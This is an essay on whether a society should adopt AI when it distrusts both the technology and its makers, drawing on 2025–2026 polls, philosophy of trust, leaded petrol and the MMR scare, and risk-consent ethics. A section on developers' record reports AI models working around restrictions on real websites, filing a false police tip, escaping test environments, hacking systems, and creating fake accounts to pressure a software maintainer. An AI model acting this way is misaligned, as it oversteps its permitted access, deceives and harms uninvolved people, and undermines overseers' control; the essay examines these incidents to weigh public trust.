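# Adopting a Powerful, Risky Technology When Neither It nor Its Developers Are Trusted

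## The question, and how far AI and its makers are distrusted today

Scholars of public policy, economics and political philosophy study what a society should do about an invention that could change most of its economy but could also do grave harm. Steam engines, motor cars, nuclear reactors, vaccines and gene technology all raised some form of this question, and artificial intelligence (AI) raises it now. The question is hardest when people trust neither the technology nor its developers and still have to decide whether to adopt it, how fast and on what terms.

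### Terms

Adoption means using a technology on such a scale that a society comes to depend on it. This excludes research and limited trials that the organisers can easily call off. A hospital that could not run its records office for a week without a chatbot has adopted AI in this sense, but a country where half the adults have tried one has not necessarily done so. A society can refuse to adopt a technology and still fund research on it, which is often how it learns whether to adopt it.

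A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads to most sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Refusing a single pesticide means giving up whatever it would have done, but a country that refused electricity in 1890 would also have forgone the refrigerator and the radio, which nobody at the time could have listed as benefits. The harms are just as hard to list in advance, and some may be irreversible, so that stopping the technology later would not undo them. Recalling faulty cars prevents further crashes, whereas recalling an engineered organism may not prevent any further harm if it has already spread in the wild.

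"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A society that distrusts a technology can restrict it by law, banning or limiting its development or use. A ban may be permanent or cover only some uses. A moratorium is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met.

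Verification means checking claims about a technology or its developer against evidence the developer does not control. One form is the audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices. Verification lets people rely less on the developer's word, but they need to believe the examiner.

Conditional trust is limited permission that the authorities widen, narrow or withdraw according to observed conduct and results. A learner's driving licence works this way. The arrangement depends on how well the authorities can observe conduct and results, and on their power to withdraw the permission.

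People often confuse trust with trustworthiness and reliance. Trustworthiness is actually being honest, competent and reliable, whether or not others believe it. A fraudulent company can have an excellent reputation for years. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, as a commuter does when she takes the bus even though she thinks the company's managers are dishonest.

### Two kinds of distrust

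People often distrust a technology's developers without distrusting the technology itself, or the reverse. Distrusting the developers means believing that those who build or sell the technology will not be honest about its risks or will not put public safety first. Distrusting the technology means believing that it may do harm even if its developers are honest and careful.

| | People trust the developer | People distrust the developer |
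|---|---|---|
| **People trust the technology** | Passenger lifts from an established maker | Infant milk powder in China after the 2008 contamination scandal |
| **People distrust the technology** | An early gene-therapy trial at a respected teaching hospital | Frontier AI in the United States in 2026 |

In 2008 Chinese parents learned that dairy companies had sold milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk look rich in protein. They had reason to distrust the companies but not milk powder itself. Many who could afford it switched to foreign brands, and a competent laboratory could test a tin. When buyers distrust only the developer, they can change suppliers or check the product, because they know what a good one is like.

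The gene-therapy patient has the opposite problem. The treatment may hurt her in ways no one has seen before. Her doctors' honesty partly makes up for what she doesn't know, because she expects them to tell her what they know and to stop if the results turn bad.

Someone who distrusts both has neither remedy. The developers know most about the danger because they ran the tests, built the safeguards and watched the failures, but the public does not believe them. Outsiders cannot simply check the product against a known standard either, because nobody has long experience of how it behaves.

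Even warnings from AI developers do little to resolve distrust. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A statement against the speaker's commercial interest normally deserves more belief than a reassurance, but a slowdown that binds every competitor may do the leading company little harm. Listeners who already doubt the speaker's motives can take the warning as a bid for favourable rules or an advertisement for the product's power.

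Experts outside the companies are the obvious alternative to developers as a source of trust, but so far they have not closed the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes a 2024 comparison between the American public and 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. It found that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The comparison does not establish that the public heard the experts and disbelieved them, but a suspicious listener will notice that the experts were judging the future of their own field.

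### What Americans told pollsters

Polls measure trust, not whether it is deserved. Many also fail to distinguish trust in AI from trust in the companies that make it and the government that regulates it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its long-running question about concern and excitement over AI. In September, the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, polled Americans on the pace of AI development and on the political parties. Labow (2026) reported the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) is the best source on trust in information from AI systems, although its fieldwork dates from November 2025.

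| Object of trust | Question | Survey of US adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | Does its increased use make you more concerned or more excited? | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 people | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AI's effect on society | Positive or negative over the next 20 years? | Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 people | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both |
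| Information from AI | How much do you trust it? | NORC, 7–9 November 2025, 1,090 people | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all |
| AI companies | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Gottfried and colleagues, as above | 59% not too much or no confidence |
| Government | How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | Gottfried and colleagues, as above | 67% not too much or no confidence |
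| Political parties | Which would do a better job of handling AI? | Labow, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 people | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples rather than volunteers, and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every case. The size of the positive minority depended heavily on the wording of the question, but about half of Americans were worried however it was asked. Pew offered a middle answer, which more than a third of people chose, leaving only 9% on the positive side. When Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

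Roser also cites a September poll in which Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But that majority depends on the "somewhat concerned" group, and a person can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned are stronger evidence, and they are still a large share of respondents.

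*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) covers the most recent Pew survey, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026 with 5,273 adults. It reports more worry that AI is moving too fast, and sharp rises in the share who expect it to harm the environment and school education. Young adults account for much of the change. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% already thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

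People distrust some uses of AI more than others. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet the same respondents were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. Many of them, then, object to AI working unsupervised, which is an objection to the terms of adoption more than to the technology.

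Confidence in AI companies is low but steady. In February 2026, 59% doubted them, the same share as in 2024. Doubt is now more common among Democrats (65%) than Republicans (53%), whereas two years earlier the parties barely differed.

Polls find more distrust of named executives than of "companies". Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, describes a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab that asked 1,088 respondents whether they trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly. Majorities distrusted all nine, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. Lahiri doesn't say how respondents were sampled. Roser left out polls of self-selected volunteers because they can be unreliable: in one, 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%. The wording also differs between pollsters.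 YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a single-question poll from November, invited respondents to judge character, and a person may think an executive untrustworthy but still expect the firm to test its products properly. Pew's question about companies is closer to what a regulator would want to know.

Doubt about government is the most widespread of the three, and it is partisan. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, with a Republican in office, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Some of this distrust of regulation is evidently distrust of whoever is in office. A change of president would mostly shift that distrust from one party's supporters to the other's, not end it. Ortutay and Sanders add that 67% disapproved of President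 Trump's handling of AI, while about eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a high priority. These answers are compatible, since people can want the government to oversee AI and still think the current one is doing it badly.

When people distrust both the developer and the technology, the natural alternative to the developer's word is a regulator's. But more Americans doubt the regulator than doubt the companies, which makes this cell of the table a harder case.

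### Why use keeps growing

Meanwhile, Americans have taken up AI quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. They also found that 24% use one every day. NORC found that daily personal use of AI rose from 15% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%.

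The evidence indicates that a large rise in AI use has not reassured people. The usual summary, that trust falls as use rises, is roughly right but imprecise about what the pollsters measured. The clearest long-run change is in worry. Lahiri notes that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021, against 52% now, though Pew's 2021 question referred to "computer programs". Most of that increase had happened by June 2025, when the figure was already 50%. Distrust of the companies has stayed level since 2024, while distrust of government has grown by five points. NORC asked about trust in AI's answers only once, so its result can't show a trend.

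Benefit explains part of this. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. That 30% is high given that half the sample does not use them. People also expect less harm to themselves than to society. For their own lives, 31% foresee a negative effect and 23% a positive one, compared with 40% and 16% for society. Someone with those views can reasonably use a chatbot at work and still want AI development to slow down, because giving up the chatbot alone would lose her the benefit without reducing the risk to society.

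Some AI use is barely voluntary. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work, some of them presumably because their employer introduced them. Lahiri describes AI appearing in televisions, email, music and schoolwork, and says that for a lot of people the experience has been more bad than good. Habit probably also contributes to use, although none of these surveys distinguishes using AI out of habit from using it because it helps.

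People also rely on AI that they know to be unreliable. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots has grown since 2025, and 57% of those who do say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

NORC suggests, more hopefully, that familiarity builds confidence. Eight in ten daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with two in ten of those who never use it. But NORC surveyed people at only one point in time, and those who already trusted AI would naturally have been the first to use it daily. Use by itself also doesn't seem to ease worry about AI's effect on society. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, against 37% of those over 50. In NORC's survey, 55% of the under-30s trusted AI's information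 at least somewhat, slightly above the national average. They seem to find the tool fairly dependable but fear what it will do to society, and better answers from a chatbot will do little to reduce that fear.

### Outside the United States

Much of the world sees AI differently. The most useful comparison in the AI Index comes from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Overall, 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, though 52% said the products made them nervous. 54% said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and the national figures for that question are below.

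| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| United States | 31% |
| Japan | 32% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| France | 42% |
| Germany | 49% |
| India | 65% |
| Malaysia | 73% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Singapore | 81% |

Wealth alone does not explain the ranking. Singapore, one of the richest countries, ranks first, while Hungary, at 33%, ranks near the bottom with Japan. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Pew asked a similar question in the same spring and found that 44% of Americans trusted their government on AI, thirteen points more than Ipsos found.

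China is missing from that ranking, but on other questions its people were among the least worried. Ipsos found that excitement about AI in China was among the highest it recorded. Fewer than half of respondents there were nervous, and 78% expected AI to save them time. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, also reported in the AI Index, found that more than 80% of employees in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used AI regularly at work, and that trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half of employees used it regularly, and trust was between 40% and 48%.

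The real differences between countries are probably somewhat smaller than these figures. The Melbourne researchers surveyed people online, which in poorer countries tends to reach urban and well-educated people, although they report that the differences remain after adjusting for age and education. People who live under governments that punish criticism may also give the answer they consider safe. Both effects would exaggerate trust in some of the highest-scoring countries, but they are unlikely to explain a fifty-point gap between the United States and Singapore. Attitudes can also change within a year, as in India, where the share of people nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

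Europe falls in between. Lahiri cites a survey for the European Commission in which 55% of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years and 35% negatively. In the same survey, 84% wanted AI and robots to be managed carefully.

Distrust of AI, its makers and its regulators all at once is clearest in the United States, with milder versions in Britain, Japan and parts of Europe. People who trust their own government face the problem in another form, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most widely used models. Someone in Singapore who trusts the local regulator, for example, still depends on a model from a company that answers first to Washington or Beijing. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

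## Whether distrust is a reason to refuse a technology

People who distrust the makers of a technology often conclude that society should do without it. Written out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public has no good ground to believe the developers' assurances that the technology is safe enough.
2. Without those assurances, the public cannot know that the risk is acceptable.
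3. A society should not take a grave risk unless it knows that the risk is acceptable.
4. So society should refuse the technology.

The argument assumes only that the public doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous, so a developer can't answer it by saying that nobody has demonstrated any harm. The premises support refusal only until there is better evidence. They also count more against adopting the technology than against research that might supply that evidence.

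### Relying on people without trusting them

People often depend on those they distrust. *Trust and Antitrust*, an influential 1986 article by the philosopher Baier, describes shoppers who have to keep using the local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned food on its shelves. They no longer trust, but they can still rely on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards and the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which is why people feel betrayed when it fails. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day.

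Relying on a distrusted company makes sense only if the company would suffer for its failures. A crash could ruin an airline, but a company faces much less risk if its product harms people slowly or in ways that nobody can trace.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Karen Jones thinks they can't, because "one can only trust things that have wills", and calls her old car reliable rather than trustworthy. Nickel (2011) quotes Jones in *Trust in Technological Systems* but disagrees. Nickel argues that a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition, not on Honda's employees, who do nothing at that moment. If the car won't start, the driver gets angry at it, though she wouldn't get angry at a coin for landing tails. Nickel infers that she feels entitled to the car's performance and doesn't merely predict it. Myskja (2024), in *Public Trust in Technology*, uses "technology"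 to include the scientists, companies and regulators around the machine, who can betray people.

Doubts about a technology and doubts about its developers require different evidence, which matters when deciding whether to adopt it. Tests can address doubts about the technology, but doubts about its developers call for evidence of how they behave. A society can have one kind of evidence without the other.

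Distrust is also more than a lack of trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains, a person can neither trust nor distrust someone. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz discusses Katherine Hawley's view that to distrust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and yet not rely on her to meet it. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but she doesn't distrust them either, because they never committed to it. D'Cruz doubts that this account is complete. A financier who buys insurance against other people's loan defaults believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and expects them to break it, but "distrust" seems the wrong word because he stands to profit. D'Cruz suggests that the missing element may be a sense of threat.

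A lack of trust is enough for the argument for refusal, even without distrust in Hawley's sense. The public has hardly more reason to believe a new company with no record than a known liar. The remedies differ, however, because the new company can build a record, while people will have little reason to believe whatever the liar says next. Polls tend to group distrust with a mere lack of trust. The Americans who told Pew that they lacked confidence in AI companies include both people who expect the companies to break their word and people who have no reason to rely on it.

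### When distrust is a mistake

One objection to the argument is that the public may be wrong about the developers. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust only in those who deserve it, and that more trust is not in itself an improvement. In *Trust & Tech Governance*, a report on how regulators can earn trust, Sutcliffe quotes O'Neill's advice on how to restore it, which is to "first be trustworthy" and then provide good evidence that you are. On this view, a campaign to make the public more trusting does harm if the developers don't deserve that trust. Distrusting an honest developer is also an error, and it can deprive people of a useful product.

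D'Cruz quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier's list of conduct that warrants distrust, which includes lying, breaking promises, manipulation, incompetence and lack of concern for others. But people may also distrust an industry because bad news affects them more than good news does, and the psychologist Paul Slovic found evidence of this effect.

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 university students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and rate how strongly each of 45 invented news items about its management would raise or lower their trust. The bad news had far more effect than the good news. A cover-up of a safety problem lowered trust sharply, while a year without any reported problem hardly raised it. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority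 to shut the plant down. Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

The students may have been rational. A cover-up is strong evidence of bad management, but a year without incidents is only weak evidence of good management, because a badly run plant can have one too. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) reanalysed Slovic's data and found less asymmetry for the plant's general policies than for specific events. In their follow-up study, good policies in the drug industry affected trust more than bad ones did.

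People's reactions to news about a technology also depend on what they already think of it. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, and bad news outweighed good mainly among the undecided.

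The asymmetry also appears outside Western countries. Liang (2026) ran an experiment with 1,973 people in China, reported in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* Some read about a street seller who changed his frying oil every day, others read about a restaurant manager who had not changed his for a long time, and a control group read nothing. The bad story lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good one raised it by 0.23. However, Liang measured trust in people generally, and the effects on trust in a regulated industry may differ.

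Given these studies, polls are a poor guide to how developers behave. The public may take years to notice that a company has reformed, and may trust a company that has never had an accident more than it has earned. But this objection weakens the first premise less than one might expect, because the premise concerns the public's grounds for trust. Even an honest company has given people no reason to believe it if it has given them no evidence of its honesty.

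### Evidence that does not depend on the developer

The second premise is weaker, because developers are rarely the only possible source of evidence. Myskja builds on this with an argument from Kant, who thought adults were lazy and cowardly if they handed over their judgment to "a book that understands for me" or a doctor who chooses their diet. Yet nobody can personally check the water supply, the phone network and the contents of every tin. Myskja's solution, taken from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, is to make distrust an institution. A public body employs experts who assume that a technology is faulty and search systematically for the faults. Citizens who know this and can look up the findings are no longer trusting lazily.

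Myskja argues that citizens even have a duty to trust on these terms, because they ought to uphold a state governed by law and a modern state cannot function without its basic technologies. The duty lapses if there is no structure for criticism. Myskja also rejects some biotechnologists' argument that people must trust gene technology because the world needs it for food. To accept this, people would first have to trust the biotechnologists about what the world needs.

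Myskja adds that ordinary safety testing may address the wrong worry, because much of the opposition to genetically modified food concerns who will own the seeds and who will gain from them. Showing that a maize plant is safe to eat does not address those concerns, so Myskja wants a separate public assessment of whether the benefits are real and fairly shared.

But people may distrust the examiners as well. *Public Trust and Biotech Innovation*, by the philosopher Wolf, describes a 1990 poll about a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Only 29% of respondents believed that the federal government would research the site's safety honestly, and 52% thought it would build the store whether or not the site was safe. Wolf allows that the distrustful respondents may have been right, and sets out five conditions a regulator would have to meet to deserve trust.

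The first condition is to manage risks effectively and fairly. A technology that does more good than harm can still fail this condition if rich people get the benefits and poor people bear the risks without having agreed to them. The second condition is that regulation be based on science, which for Wolf means that scrutiny increases with actual risk. The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) used to regulate many modified plants because their makers had used a particular soil bacterium to insert the genes, although this method did not make the plants more likely to become pests. The agency called this science-based because it had used scientific data, but the data were not relevant to the danger.

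Truthfulness is the third condition, and it rules out confusing language as well as lies. The fourth is transparency, which Wolf also treats as a test of the other conditions. Understanding a regulator's decisions should increase people's trust if it is doing its job well and reduce it if not. Finally, a regulator must respond to the public without simply regulating whatever the public fears. Slovic found that people wanted more protection from falling satellites than from swimming pools, which kill far more people.

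Wolf then applies these conditions to a 2020 USDA rule that lets developers decide for themselves whether many of their new crops are exempt from regulation. Officials expected that only about 1% of engineered plants might fail to qualify for exemption or early release from regulation. Wolf judges the rule seriously flawed. A sceptic could add that it again makes the developer's word the main evidence, now with the government's endorsement.

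So the second premise is true in only some countries and industries. It is false where a competent body has its own evidence and can act on it, but true where the regulator depends on what the company chooses to submit, even if the public trusts that regulator.

### Refusal is also a risk

The third premise is that a society should not take a grave risk unless it knows the risk to be acceptable. Taken literally, this gives no advice, because refusing a technology also risks grave harm, and a society seldom knows that risk to be acceptable either. Wolf criticizes the USDA's rule, but also blames the European Union's much stricter regime for discouraging farmers in poor countries from adopting modified crops, some of which they urgently needed. People tend to overlook this kind of harm because it leaves things as they were.

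A defender of the premise can reply that refusal is easier to undo than approval. A country that turns down a crop this year can approve it next year, whereas approval may do irreversible harm. This reply is good when refusal really is easier to undo, but it is weaker for a vaccine during an epidemic, because later approval cannot help the people who died while the government waited.

A more modest premise avoids the problem. When a technology could do grave and irreversible harm, and waiting would do much less harm, a society should wait for evidence that does not come from the developer. This premise supports a moratorium with a stated condition for ending it, but not permanent refusal. It doesn't support even a moratorium until someone has estimated how much harm waiting would do.

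### Leaded petrol and the MMR vaccine

Leaded petrol shows what can happen when officials override well-founded distrust. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and sales began in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 five workers who made the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery, had taken time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, yet after the deaths he washed his hands in the compound in front of reporters to persuade them that it was harmless.

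*A "Gift of God"?* (David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, 1985) reconstructs the controversy over leaded gasoline. The companies had paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the fuel and secured the right to approve the findings before publication. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

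The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of outside experts, roughly the kind of check that could have answered the doubters. Given about seven months, the committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 reported no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer use might reveal harm and asked for further research, but the government did not fund it, and industry paid for most research on the subject over the next four decades. The United States finally banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children.

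The committee was independent enough, but it studied adult men over a few months when the main danger was to children over many years. Outside evidence can replace a developer's assurances only if it addresses the harm in question. The modest premise would have led to the right decision here, because the harm was irreversible and engines could have run on other fuels, including blends with alcohol.

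By contrast, the scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, was followed by a rise in measles. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital, and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a possible link between the vaccine and the conditions of twelve children, most of whom had autism or similar disorders. Wakefield told the press that children should have the three vaccines separately. In England the share of two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

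The journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's makers had been paying Wakefield. *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) compared Wakefield's paper with the children's medical records and found that he had misreported the cases. *The Lancet* had retracted the paper in 2010.

Parents had some reason to doubt official assurances. British ministers had said for years that beef was safe, and in 1996 they had to admit that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably infected people. But by 2002 parents did not need to rely on the word of ministers or manufacturers about MMR. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid et al., 2002) followed 537,303 Danish children and found no more autism among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated. Refusing the vaccine also meant accepting the risk of measles,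 which doctors understood well.

Despite their distrust, these parents still relied on somebody's word. Many stopped believing the government and started believing Wakefield, whose finances and data they had even less chance of checking.

### How far AI developers deserve distrust

Govier's list suggests judging frontier AI companies on each quality separately, because a company can be honest but incompetent, or competent but indifferent to the public. The companies' record for 2026 is worst on competence.

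Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Slow detection should be judged differently from slow reporting, because a company that doesn't notice what its model is doing has poor monitoring, while one that notices and keeps quiet is closer to dishonesty.

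OpenAI also temporarily lost control of a research model, which gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

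These steps count in the companies' favour. Pausing the training of a frontier model is expensive when competitors carry on, and a company indifferent to the danger would have had little reason to do it. But in each case the company judged for itself when it was safe to resume.

The self-reporting is harder to weigh. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, which is evidence of honesty but also means the public cannot tell what they left out. Disclosure may also hurt them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A rival that looked less carefully or disclosed less would have a cleaner record. If the public trusts developers less after every admission, as Slovic's students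 probably would have, it will reward companies for disclosing less.

Outside examiners have had accidents too. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without some safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted, and published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

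The most troubling evidence comes from employees. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

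These employees know more than any outsider, and a halt would hurt their employers, so their warnings should be taken seriously. However, the source is a news report about what many employees believe, not a survey of the staff. The warnings are mainly evidence for distrusting the technology and don't show that the companies lied, since an honest and careful developer might find the same models just as hard to control.

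This record provides good evidence that the companies cannot yet reliably control or monitor their own models, which is enough for the first premise. It does not prove the charge that they routinely deceive the public about safety. If a developer does not know what its model will do, its sincere assurance that the model is safe is weak evidence, although its reports of failures may well be accurate.

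All of the incidents happened during tests, research or internal use, so refusing adoption while research continues would not have prevented any of them.

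## Who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone

In July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test. Even if the test did no harm, the maintainer could complain that strangers had accepted a risk for someone else.

Consent is a separate issue from safety. A surgeon who cuts out a sleeping patient's mole without asking wrongs her, even if the mole was cancerous and removing it saves her life. A man who accepts a lift from a drunk driver has consented to a foolish risk. So even if a society had excellent evidence that a technology was worth its dangers, it would still have to decide who may accept those dangers for people who did not choose them.

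### How much risk people put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the American engineer Starr (1969) used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, by what the average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, by what the technology added to a person's income. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

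Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance by trial, error and correction. That is especially doubtful for involuntary risks. A family living downwind of a coal plant in 1960 may have breathed the soot because they couldn't afford to move, so we can't infer from what they endured what they would have agreed to. Averages also hide who bears the risk. Starr calculated that the risk of death in the Vietnam War was close to the ordinary risk from disease for American society as a whole, but about ten times the normal death rate for people of military age.

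In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people directly about the risks of 30 activities and technologies, in a small survey in Oregon. Respondents thought most of the existing risks were too high, which counts against treating existing levels as accepted. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr would have predicted, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, dreaded or hard to control, and involuntary risks are often all of these. Lack of choice alone therefore can't explain the factor of 1,000, though it clearly matters to people.

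### Individual consent, total benefit and fair exchange

The strictest view is that nobody may expose another person to a risk without their agreement. Medical research comes close to this. Doctors need a volunteer's consent, and ethics committees usually also want the risks to be reasonable given what that volunteer might gain, however much future patients might benefit.

Outside medicine, the rule would let anyone veto almost anything. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that society would be impossible if the small chance of killing someone were enough to forbid driving. It adds that nobody has proposed a credible way to decide how low a probability must be for the right against risk to lapse, and that any cut-off that ignores benefits is implausible. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander may be acceptable for an ambulance but outrageous for a prank.

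With frontier AI there is no agreed probability to compare with the cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that fully known probabilities hardly exist outside textbook examples with dice and coins. A developer who needed the consent of eight billion people would never get it, whatever the odds. Someone with an incurable disease might object that she had not consented to a ban either. Defenders of the veto can answer that failing to help her is different from endangering her. That reply is fair when a company simply decides not to build something, but weaker when a government forbids her to use a treatment that a willing company would sell her.

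In conventional risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if its total benefit exceeds its total harm, no matter who gets which, so no one has a veto. This allows cars and ambulances, but it would also allow a factory to poison a village if enough customers elsewhere each saved a little money. Some economists require only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, but this doesn't help the villagers unless someone actually compensates them.

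A calculation of expected benefits and harms can give almost any answer for a technology nobody can opt out of. Suppose a new AI system had a 95% chance of making everyone much richer and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The answer would depend on the value the analyst put on human extinction, and in reality the analyst would have to guess the percentages too. The method also gives great power to whoever does the calculation, so a public that distrusts both the developers and the government has little reason to accept the result.

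The philosopher Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but not a veto. The right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Neighbours who drive endanger each other, for example, but both gain from being able to travel. The poisoned villagers can complain that they get nothing in return for their risk, and on this view a benefit to other people, however large, does not answer their complaint.

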